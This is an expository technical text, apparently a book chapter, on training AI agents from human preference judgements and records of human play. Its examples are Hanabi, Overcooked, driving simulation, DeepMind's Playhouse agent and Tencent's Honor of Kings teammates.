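| Policy | Short | Medium | Long | Average value to people who like short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 |
| Trained on the pooled reward | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.70 |
| Trained on this group's own reward | 71% | 26% | 4% | 2.64 |

By symmetry, the other group does equally badly. Pooling the comparisons has wasted nearly all the information in them. A weaker penalty would push the policy towards medium answers, which are everyone's second choice.

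Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to mixed groups ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Suppose 60% of judges slightly prefer a medical answer with a joke in it, and 40% find the joke deeply upsetting. If everyone answers consistently, the version with the joke gets the higher score. The paper proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded, such as who the judge was, affects the verdict.

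One way to handle disagreement among judges is to fit a separate reward model for each group. If the judges' groups were not recorded, an algorithm can guess each judge's group from their answers, refit the groups' reward models and repeat until the guesses stop changing. This requires several answers from each judge. With only one anonymous answer each, two equally large groups with opposite tastes look the same as people answering at random. The designer also has to know which group a new user belongs to or find a compromise, for example by maximising the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Separate models can make sycophancy worse if the groups differ in beliefs as well as tastes, since each group would get the answers it already agrees with.

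Another response is to stop using scores, because scores always put the options in order and so cannot represent a cycle. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks A first because of its large margin over B, even though most people prefer C to A.

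In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead learn a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. They then look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In this example, that policy gives C three-fifths of the time and A and B one-fifth each, and it wins exactly half the time against every alternative. Such a policy always exists, but it can involve choosing answers at random, and it still gives everyone the same mixture.

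Disagreement among the judges is a particular problem in coordination. If half of them keep left in a corridor and half keep right, a pooled reward scores the two habits equally. A policy that keeps left half the time then ties with every alternative, yet it collides with half the people it meets. The agent needs to know which habit its current partner has, and neither the pooled scores nor the pooled preferences contain that information.

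## Fine-tuning a coordination policy on records of human play

Unlike pooled judgements, records of play often show which convention a person follows, because they pair each action with what the person had just seen. An agent can imitate the recorded players, train with a copy of them, or train for a high score with a penalty for departing from what they did.

### Copying the players

Behavioural cloning needs only records of human play, but in Hanabi the clones lose games that the people they copy would have won. Dizdarević and colleagues trained two clones on their 101,096 two-player games, in which people averaged 23.1 points. Playing with copies of themselves, the clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. Two clones trained on the 46,525 three-player games scored zero in 66% and 76%. One odd move by a clone can lead to a position that the records barely cover, where another odd move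 is more likely.

A clone can also play better than the people in the records. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 235,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, in which players averaged 15.9 points. The clone averaged 19.7 when paired with a copy of itself. It always chose the move it rated most probable, which filters out mistakes that individuals make occasionally.

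Filtering out mistakes helps less when the players are strong, because much of their advantage comes from planning ahead. In chess, for example, the strongest of the leading models that imitate human players copied players rated 1900 to 1999, but played below those players' level in all but the fastest games (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*).

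### Practising with a clone

A clone can serve as a practice partner instead of as the finished agent. It is then called a human model, a policy that imitates people and stands in for them during training. A policy that scores as highly as possible with this fixed partner is called a best response to it. A best response doesn't have to play like a person, but it has to anticipate what a person is likely to do next.

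Carroll and colleagues trained best responses to human models in Overcooked. For each kitchen, they kept between 12 and 17 games played by pairs of people, after discarding the weakest. They divided the games into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone served as the human model for training, and the other as a human proxy, a fixed test partner that stands in for real people. They then trained the agent with PPO, treating the human model's moves as part of the environment. The agent did best when it began in self-play and switched gradually to the human model.

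They compared this agent with self-play agents and with agents from population-based training, in which a group of agents practise with one another and altered copies of the strongest replace the weakest. Both kinds scored very well with their own training partners but struggled to match the clone's score with the human proxy. The best response scored much higher with the proxy and came closer to an agent trained with the proxy itself.

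The team then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The best response scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, a person paired with the best response outscored two people playing together.

The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the proxy cannot do. The best response also did worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the human model was very poor.

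It is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning human habits. Clones are erratic, so practising with one also takes the agent into situations that self-play never reaches, and this wider experience may explain some of the benefit. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also widen an agent's experience and it didn't help. Gessler and colleagues later found that starting training from a wider range of positions fixes much of the trouble with self-play agents, which makes the explanation more plausible.

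In Coordination Ring, though, the best response seemed to have learned something about people. It kept to the shorter path when fetching soup with a plate, even if a person was in the way, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

### Exploiting the human model

Reinforcement learning finds whatever works with the human model, even if it would not work with a person. Suppose nobody in the corridor records walks backwards, so the clone's reaction to someone doing so is arbitrary. If the clone happens to stand still, the agent can learn to walk backwards every time, which will baffle a real person. Reinforcement learning exploits errors in the human model just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

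Carroll and colleagues saw how much such errors can matter when they replaced reinforcement learning with a planning program. The program did well when it planned using the exact proxy it would play with. When it planned using the human model but played with the proxy, it got stuck in loops, even though both models were cloned from the same group of players.

Hu and colleagues trained a plain best response to their Hanabi clone, and the pair averaged 23.2 points. Because the clone averages 19.7 with a copy of itself, they suspected that the agent was exploiting flaws in the clone. They also point out that a clone of mostly average players gives an agent little practice with strong ones.

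### Searching close to human play

Jacob and colleagues developed a way to improve on a clone without moving far from it, called piKL. Before each move, a search program tries the possible actions in simulation and estimates the value $Q$ of each. A purely competitive program would take the action with the highest value. In the version that Hu and colleagues use for Hanabi, piKL chooses each action with probability

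$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)\, e^{Q(\tau,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the clone. This is the solution to the KL-penalised objective again, with the estimated value in place of the learned reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

Suppose people give one hint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the search finds that the rarer hint is worth half a point more. piKL then gives the rarer hint 15% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 94% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. The two hints become equally likely when the rarer one is better by $\lambda \log 9$, which is 2.2 points for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.22 for $\lambda = 0.1$. A small $\lambda$ therefore keeps the usual human choice only when the alternatives are worth nearly the same.

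Jacob and colleagues found that adding a moderate amount of search to a policy cloned from human games made its play both stronger and more human. In chess, search raised the accuracy with which a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the policy with search won more than 90% of games against the clone alone and still predicted human moves better. The gain in chess was much smaller for players rated around 1100, which fits the idea that stronger players plan further ahead.

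### Three steps for Hanabi

Hu and colleagues extended piKL in a method called piKL3, which starts by building a better human model. They ran piKL for both players to generate 250,000 games, with values of $\lambda$ centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent different levels of skill. Then they trained a new model to imitate those games, with the approximate value of $\lambda$ as an input. Paired with a copy of itself, the new model averaged 21.8 points at its weakest setting and 22.7 at its strongest, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

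Next they trained a best response to this model using Q-learning, which learns an estimate of each action's value. They changed the rule for choosing actions so that the agent picks the one with the highest

$$Q(\tau,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid \tau)$$

With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, an action that people take nine times as often as another gets an advantage of 0.22 points. This matters mainly when the actions are otherwise almost equally good, and it makes the agent less likely to pick a strange action for a small gain that might exist only with this partner.

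In the last step, which happens during play, piKL searches again on each of the agent's turns, staying close to the best response. People sometimes create positions that never came up in training, where a neural network's choice can be arbitrarily bad. Looking a few moves ahead is often enough to catch the worst mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested the method with 56 volunteers, who rated their own skill and ranged from newcomers to experts. Each volunteer played with a plain best response, piKL3 and a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and the volunteers didn't know which partner they were playing with.

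| Partner | All 56 | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 23.1 |
| Plain best response | 16.7 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| piKL3 | 17.2 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

The paper reports that both agents outperformed the human experts, but the evidence is modest. Overall, piKL3 led the experts by 2.6 points, a lead only about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the games as independent. The difference between the two agents is too small to show that either is better.

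The scores are more informative when split by skill. Two experts together scored 23.1, far above any pairing with an agent, because serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. The same experts averaged only 9.1 with beginners, who probably didn't know those conventions. Both agents, which had trained on records from a website with a broad mix of players, were better partners than the human experts for beginners and intermediate players, but worse for experts.

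To compare the two agents, Hu and colleagues had experts each play up to 20 games, alternating between the agents. The plain best response averaged 21.2 points over 111 games and reached a perfect score in 22.5% of them. piKL3 averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and reached a perfect score in 31.9%. The probabilities of seeing such differences by chance were 0.097 and 0.058, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The experts also knew which agent they were playing with. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test the three steps separately, so the study does not show which of them helped.

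### A penalty inside self-play

Search is expensive. Generating the 250,000 games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. A cheaper approach is to put the penalty into ordinary self-play, which Dizdarević and colleagues did in a method called HDR-IPPO (human-data-regularised independent PPO). "Independent" means that each player learns from its own observations and treats its partners as part of the environment. Training starts from a copy of the clone and minimises

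$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{game}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{game}}$ is the PPO objective for the game score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better. At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain self-play. At $\lambda = 1$ the game score has no influence.

HDR-IPPO puts the clone first in the KL divergence and the trained policy second, the reverse of the usual order in language-model training. The penalty is therefore averaged over what the clone would do, and it becomes infinite if the policy never takes an action that the clone sometimes takes. In the usual order, the penalty is averaged over what the trained policy does, and it becomes infinite if that policy sometimes takes an action that the reference policy never takes.

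Suppose an agent copies the clone half the time and otherwise takes an action that no person ever takes. The language-model penalty is infinite, but the HDR-IPPO penalty is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. The HDR-IPPO penalty is therefore severe when an agent drops a human habit but mild when it adds a strange one. This may suit self-play, because the agent's partners are copies of itself, so it keeps seeing the less common things that people do. Dizdarević and colleagues tested only this direction of the penalty, so it is unclear how much the choice matters in practice.

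Minimising this penalty amounts to behavioural cloning with the clone as the teacher, except that training uses the situations the new policy gets into instead of those in the records. This is useful as long as the clone behaves sensibly in the situations the policy gets into. When a situation is far from anything in the records, the clone's action is a guess, and the penalty pulls the agent towards it.

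### Why the penalty selects the human convention

In the corridor example, passing earns 1 and colliding earns 0. Suppose the clone keeps left nine times in ten. An agent that nearly always keeps left and one that nearly always keeps right score equally in self-play, but the penalty favors the first because it behaves more like the clone.

| Agent | Self-play score | HDR-IPPO penalty | Language-model penalty |
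|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left 99% of the time | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Keeps right 99% of the time | 0.98 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| Always keeps left | 1 | Infinite | 0.11 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent that mostly keeps left has a net value of $0.9 \times 0.98 - 0.1 \times 0.14 = 0.87$, and the one that mostly keeps right has a net value of 0.50. Both directions of the KL penalty favor the human convention. The two directions differ for an agent that always keeps left, because the HDR-IPPO penalty requires it to keep right occasionally, as people do.

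Self-play can still settle on the wrong convention if the penalty is weak. If $p$ is the probability of keeping left, the slope of the net value is

$$(1-\lambda)(4p-2) + \lambda\,\frac{0.9-p}{p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the first term is zero and the second is positive, so an undecided agent moves towards keeping left. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent that starts below about $p = 0.45$ moves towards keeping right, because the reward for matching its own copy outweighs the penalty. Once $\lambda$ is above about 0.22, the agent ends up keeping left wherever it starts. HDR-IPPO also reduces the risk of ending up on the right by starting from the clone, which is at $p = 0.9$ in this example.

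When people use two conventions equally often, such as keeping left and keeping right, the penalty is the same for both. The records can still help if something in the history shows which convention the partner follows. The Hanabi clones have a memory of the game so far, so their predictions can change when a partner does something unexpected.

### Proxies trained on 147,621 games

Dizdarević and colleagues used HDR-IPPO to build four human proxies from their 147,621 games, two for two-player and two for three-player games. These proxies are the test partners in the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. The team published only 3,079 of the games and runs the proxies on its own server, so that other researchers can't train on them. Entrants register in advance and get one set of 1,000 test games.

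Regularised training nearly eliminated the clones' zero-scoring games in self-play. In the two-player game, the share of these games fell from 11.4% to 0.10% for one proxy and from 17.7% to 0.04% for the other. In the three-player game, it fell from 76% to 0.34% and from 66% to 0.20%. Average scores rose by 3 or 4 points with two players and by about 14 to 16 with three.

The proxies became slightly less human-like in the process. Each of the two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of the moves in games it hadn't trained on, 3 percentage points below its clone in one case and 8 in the other. But several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi, and the player's actual move was among the proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. The researchers checked one proxy game move by move and found that 88% of the moves followed the H-Group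 conventions.

These tests are all indirect, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate check would be to have people play with the proxies. Until someone does this, a score in the challenge measures how well an agent coordinates with a good imitation of one community of enthusiasts.

### Training without the penalty

Starting from a clone does not by itself keep an agent's play human. Dizdarević and colleagues trained several two-player agents from the same clone, which predicted 67.4% of human moves, and changed only $\lambda$ between them. The table shows the number of perfect and zero scores in 5,000 self-play games.

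| Weight of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games | Zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without the penalty, the agent learned never to lose all its lives, but it forgot most of what it had learned about human play. It scored better than the clone in self-play but coordinated badly when paired with it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was too small to prevent this.

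A moderate penalty also produced far more perfect games than no penalty. The enthusiasts' conventions are good ways to play Hanabi, and an agent that abandons them has to invent replacements. At high penalty weights, the agent also played some disastrous games, as the clone did. The weights for the four proxies ranged from 0.1 to 0.3.

A separate three-player test started from one of the proxies' clones, which averaged 7.2 with copies of itself but 18.9 with two human proxies. It had therefore learned the conventions, even though it often failed to carry them out. Training the clone without the penalty produced an agent that averaged 4.0 with copies of itself and only 6.9 with two proxies. Longer training or other settings might have made this agent stronger, but it had already lost the conventions it shared with the proxies.

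### Working from a small set of games

The public part of the data contains 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues used 1,000 of each for training and the rest to choose between training runs. They then tested the resulting agents with the proxies.

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Self-play with no human data | 10.16 | 6.34 |
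| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to the clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 22.59 | 18.80 |

With two players, imitating the small dataset produced a very weak player that was still quite a good practice partner. The clone scored zero in most games, yet a best response to it averaged 19.41. This best response predicted human moves with only 25% accuracy, compared with 46% for the clone and 40% for HDR-IPPO, so an agent can work well with human-like partners without playing like them.

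HDR-IPPO probably did worse because it used the same weak clone to guide its own moves, so the penalty pulled the agent towards the clone's errors. It also trained with copies of itself, which could develop habits that only they shared wherever the clone's guidance was vague. The best response trained with a partner whose habits couldn't change. The methods also used different kinds of network, and the best response had no memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

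With three players, the two methods ranked in the opposite order. A best-response policy may then have to train with two unreliable clones at once, and either can ruin the game. Neither method is clearly better for small datasets in general.

With the full dataset, the best response scored 22.59 in the two-player game, almost matching the proxies' average of 22.76 when playing together. Some of that score is expected, because the agent's training and test partners learned from the same games. But the extra records still raised the score by about 3 points over the agent trained on the small dataset. A method called off-belief learning scored 21.04 without any human data, so 1,858 games were too few for these methods to beat a good agent trained without them.

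The reference policy can also come from a program instead of records of human play. Chirra and colleagues trained an agent in self-play while pulling it towards the moves of a program that a language model had written from the H-Group conventions. When paired with the challenge's proxies, this method scored higher than the others they tested, including the programs on their own.

### Losing earlier skill

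In all these cases, training began with human habits and added skill. A game company might instead have an agent that already plays well, but not in the style its customers like. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied how to change such an agent's style using only ten recorded episodes. The main danger is that the agent loses its skill in the process.

The method trains a reward model to score recorded human behaviour above the agent's own, using the same logistic loss as for preference comparisons. Nobody has to compare clips, because the human clip always counts as the preferred one. Training the agent on this reward alone often destroys its skill, because the goal changes suddenly.

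Liu and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They subtract the score that the original agent's actions would have earned in the same situations, so the reward concentrates on what the agent has yet to learn. They also introduce the new reward gradually:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{game}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{style}}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Unlike $\lambda$ in HDR-IPPO, which keeps the game score in the objective throughout, $\alpha$ eventually removes it.

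In one test, the simulated robot HalfCheetah scored 103 by the usual measure before the change of style. The target style gave ten times as much weight to moving forward, and the example of it scored 105. Training on the learned reward alone reduced the robot's score to about zero, while the full method brought it to 104.

Across twelve such tasks, Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents, including the original, by how closely each matched the target style. The full method came first in ten tasks. The gradual change seems to matter more than the subtraction, since removing it did more harm in eleven of the twelve tasks.

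The "human" recordings in these tasks came from other programs trained with different reward weights. The results are therefore good evidence about how an agent loses skill, but they don't show much about how well ten episodes capture a person's style. The robots also had no partners, whereas an agent in a cooperative game would have to keep its skill while its partners' behaviour changed as well.

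### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Driving is a natural test for these methods because it depends on conventions that a simple reward leaves out. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) used the same form of loss that HDR-IPPO later used for Hanabi. The simulated cars earned 1 point for reaching a destination, and the reward did not require them to keep to one side of the road or leave a safe distance. They learned those habits from a clone trained on 30 minutes of real driving, with a penalty weight of only 0.06.

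Each agent was tested in traffic where all the other cars replayed recorded human driving. In scenes not used in training, the collision rate of plain self-play agents rose from 8.9% among their own copies to 27.3% among the replays. For agents trained with the penalty, it rose from 6.4% to 14.7%. The clone collided about as often among the replays, at 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the agent trained with the penalty.

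When the researchers replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, cars left the road more than 12% of the time. The regularised agents left it only 2% to 4% of the time in the training scenes, so practice had corrected many of the errors in the recorded driving.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 20 billion simulated steps, over a hundred times as many as in the earlier study. They varied the amount of human driving data used to train the clone, and added a 1-point penalty to the reward for a collision or for leaving the road.

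| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and sixty times as much brought little further improvement. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. The regularised agents' remaining at-fault collisions were also less violent, and the share with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. These agents kept a greater distance and took 64 steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for plain self-play. However, they left the road about twice as often, perhaps because of errors in the clone.

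Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against the replays, much as one trains a best response to a human model. These agents caused even fewer collisions among replays, at 0.2% to 0.3%, but did worse with copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%. Their low collision rate among replays probably came partly from learning to avoid cars that never react.

The amount of driving data is surprisingly small compared with the Hanabi data. Thirty minutes of driving at ten decisions per second is about 18,000 decisions, while 1,000 Hanabi games contain about 65,000. The smaller amount probably suffices for driving because self-play already gets most of it right, so the clone only has to correct a few broad habits such as speed and distance. Hanabi players have many conventions that each apply only in particular situations, so a small set of games may contain few examples of any one convention.

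In the 200 most difficult traffic scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the regularised agents rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of those collisions were nearly unavoidable, because a replayed car keeps to its recorded path even when a real driver would brake. Replays also can't show whether people would be comfortable sharing a road with the agent.

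## Training a partner from judgements of its behaviour

Records of human play don't show whether people would like working with an agent trained on them. Researchers can find out by letting people interact with the agent and judge it, or by asking people what they want from a teammate. DeepMind used such judgements to train an agent that follows people's instructions in a virtual house, and Tencent used a survey to train agents that help a human teammate in a team battle game. Researchers have since applied similar ideas to robots that hand things to people and chatbots that work with a user over several turns.

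### Following instructions in a virtual house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's agent. The agent acts in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house that two players share for five minutes at a time. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers.

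The team recorded pairs of people playing and trained a solver on the recordings by behavioural cloning. People then played as setters with the clone. In some of these games, a second person watched the clone and took control when it was clearly failing, so the recordings also show how to recover from its mistakes.

Raters watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments of progress or regression. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up something else or knocking things over counted as regression. Raters made about 14 marks per episode, which came to 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had only one rater.

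Comparing whole episodes would have been simpler to explain to raters but much harder for them to do. In one episode a person might ask for a row of yellow fruit, and in another, in a differently arranged house, what colour a chest is, so it is hard to say which solver did better. The team could have restarted the same house with the same instruction and had raters compare two attempts, much as annotators compare two answers to one prompt. But long interactions soon diverge even from the same start, and resetting a real room for a robot is tedious.

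### From marks to rewards

Abramson and colleagues instead turned the marks into comparisons between moments of the same episode. Suppose the agent picks up the duck at 20 seconds, which gets a progress mark, and wanders into the kitchen at 40, which gets a regression mark. The moment at 30 seconds then counts as better than the moments at 10 and 50. The method doesn't compare the moments at 10 and 50 with each other, because there are marks of both kinds between them.

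The reward model assigns a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ to everything the solver has seen and heard up to time $t$, including the instruction. If only progress marks lie between an earlier time $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If only regression marks lie between them, the two utilities swap places. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied across time, which the team calls the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. If there are no marks between the two moments, the loss is proportional to the squared difference in utility, which keeps the utility steady while nothing of note happens.

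The reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

If the utilities at 10, 30 and 50 seconds are 0, 2 and 1, the agent earns 2 around the time it picks up the duck and loses 1 when it wanders off. Without discounting, the rewards over any stretch add up to the utility at the end minus the utility at the beginning.

Rewarding an agent for changes in utility avoids two problems. The first is that comparisons can't determine a constant added to every score, and this constant could reward the agent for prolonging an episode. Subtracting one score from the next cancels it. The second is that an agent rewarded with a trainer's raw praise could keep earning reward by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it. With changes in utility, it can't earn much this way as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as each pick-up raised it.

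The team also created artificial failures. For about a third of the training episodes, they added a copy in which either the instruction or the solver's words came from another episode. These copies nearly always showed a failure, such as a solver fetching a duck when asked for a ball, so they taught the model to check behaviour against the instruction. They also tried a model that predicted the marks directly, but agents trained with it did significantly worse.

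### Practising with a recording

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice episodes than people can take part in, so the team replaced the live setter with a recording. In each episode, the program recreated the house from a recorded game and replayed the setter's words and movements step by step, while the agent acted freely.

A recorded person can't react to the agent. Raters were told to count a relevant question, such as "The white or the red one?", as progress, but in a replay nobody answers it unless the original setter happened to say the right thing at the right time. The next instruction comes at its recorded time, even if the agent hasn't finished the last one. Agents can therefore learn from replays to carry out instructions, but not to hold a real conversation. The simulated cars that practised in traffic replayed from human driving had the same limitation.

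Abramson and colleagues also tried training with a cloned setter, which can respond to the agent. The resulting agents did as well as those trained on replays in live tests with people and on a fixed set of easier recorded situations, but worse on a set in which people had tried to challenge the agent. A cloned setter has to produce instructions that are varied, coherent and possible to carry out, which the team suggests is difficult.

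During this practice, the agent also kept learning to imitate the human pairs. This imitation largely replaced the KL penalty used elsewhere, and the team found that the penalty was needed only for deciding when to speak.

### What people made of the agent

In the final test, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions or questions per five-minute episode and then said whether it had succeeded. The agent trained with the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the clone, and finished its tasks sooner. The paper reports this as 92% of the human success rate in some places and 93% in others, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time.

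The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting a named object or counting objects. These agents did well on those tasks, but human judges scored them poorly when they had to continue 162 situations taken from real interactions. The six scripts don't cover many of the things people ask for or the ways they phrase requests, so the learned reward was much more useful despite its errors.

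Reward learning improved movement more than speech. The training settings may have contributed, because imitation was weighted twice as heavily as the learned reward for movement but 50 times as heavily for speech.

A further experiment tested whether a second round of feedback helps. People asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and the team used marks on those episodes to train a reward model and a new agent. People then played 66,000 episodes with the new agent. The team added marks on these episodes to the earlier ones, retrained the reward model and trained another agent, starting again from the clone. Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored higher than people on the same task. In experiments with language models, keeping the old comparisons and restarting the policy from its original state also gave the best results. The tower experiment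 covers only one task and two rounds, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would continue.

Marks on single moments can make an agent short-sighted. If a task requires a detour that raters usually mark as regression, the agent may avoid it. Every mark also has the same weight, however much the marked moment affects the final result. The discount factor of 0.96 probably makes the agent more short-sighted, because progress 50 steps ahead counts for only 13% as much as progress now.

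The experiment is strong evidence that judgements can improve an agent that acts for people in an open-ended setting. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the setter mostly talks while the solver does the work. The raters also judged whether the solver was getting the task done, not whether it was pleasant to work with.

### Credit for a teammate's success

In Honor of Kings, a popular online battle game, people and agents can play on the same team, each controlling one hero. Two teams of five compete to destroy the crystal in the other team's base. Tencent already had an agent, Wukong, that played at the level of the top 1% of human players. But it had trained only with other agents and only to win, and its play took little account of human teammates.

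Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. Players could choose up to five goals from a list of eight or add their own. The most popular was a high MVP ("most valuable player") score, which got more votes than winning. Taking part in team fights, having highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources were also in the top five. The researchers then wrote a reward for the top five goals except winning, which gave, for example, 1 point for a kill and 2 for a highlight. They based this human reward on the survey and chose its weights by hand, rather than fitting a model to comparisons.

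Adding the human's reward to the agent's own, the obvious next step, can reward the agent for things the human would have done anyway. A good player gets kills and resources without help, and the learning algorithm can credit an agent that happens to stand nearby each time. An agent that the researchers trained in this way followed its human teammate around for whole games and lost many more of them.

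Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, first measures how well the human does without special help. The original agent plays many games with a human model, and a network learns to predict the human reward still to come from each situation. Call this baseline $V_0(s)$. The team then freezes the baseline and trains the new agent. If the human goes on to collect a total reward of $G^H$ after the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the gain is

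$$\Delta(s,a) = G^H - V_0(s)$$

Another network learns $\hat{\Delta}(s)$, the average gain in that situation counting only the actions with a positive gain. The update for an action then uses

$$A(s,a) + \alpha\big[\Delta(s,a) - \hat{\Delta}(s)\big]$$

where $A$ is the ordinary advantage for the agent's own task reward, and $\alpha$, set to 2, is the weight on the human's goals.

Suppose a player would normally collect 10 points from here, and the agent has four options. Two of them help the player, with an average positive gain of 5 points, and the agent tries these two equally often.

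| Agent's action | Player's total | Gain | Gain minus average positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete with the player for a monster | 7 | −3 | −8 |
| Ignore the player | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| Escort the player | 14 | 4 | −1 |
| Leave the monster to the player | 16 | 6 | +1 |

Ignoring the player earns no credit for the 10 points. If leaving the monster has an advantage of −1 for the agent's own task, the total is $-1 + 2 \times 1 = +1$, so training still makes that action more likely.

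It is less clear why this works better than adding the human's reward. The simpler agent also used an advantage, which subtracts the player's average result with the current agent. If the agent tried all four actions equally often, that average would be 11.75, and leaving the monster would still score 6 points more than ignoring the player. Subtracting the same number from every action in a situation does not change the standard update on average. The benefit must therefore come from something else, such as less noise or clipping in PPO. The paper also mentions a filter that drops actions without a positive gain, which would change the average update, but its detailed algorithm applies the filter only when training the estimate of the average positive gain.

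The team also preserved Wukong's original skill by spending half of training on games without a human model. In the other half, the agent received a summary of the human's recent behaviour so that it could adapt to different people.

### Tests with a human model and with players

Gao, Liu and colleagues first tested each agent in 10,000 games with the same human model it had trained with. Both the Human Gain agent and the simpler one raised the model's results on all four goals, and Human Gain did best on most. The simpler agent's win rate dropped sharply, while Human Gain's fell slightly.

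The 30 surveyed players then played 20 games each. Half ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. In each game, their four teammates were either all Wukong agents or all Human Gain agents, and the players didn't know which. The researchers left out the simpler agent because it lost so often. After each game, players gave ratings from 1 to 5. For the questions on enjoyment and overall preference, 3 meant about the same as playing with human teammates.

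| Measure | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, Human Gain | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, Human Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating: reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Rating: enjoyment | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
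| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

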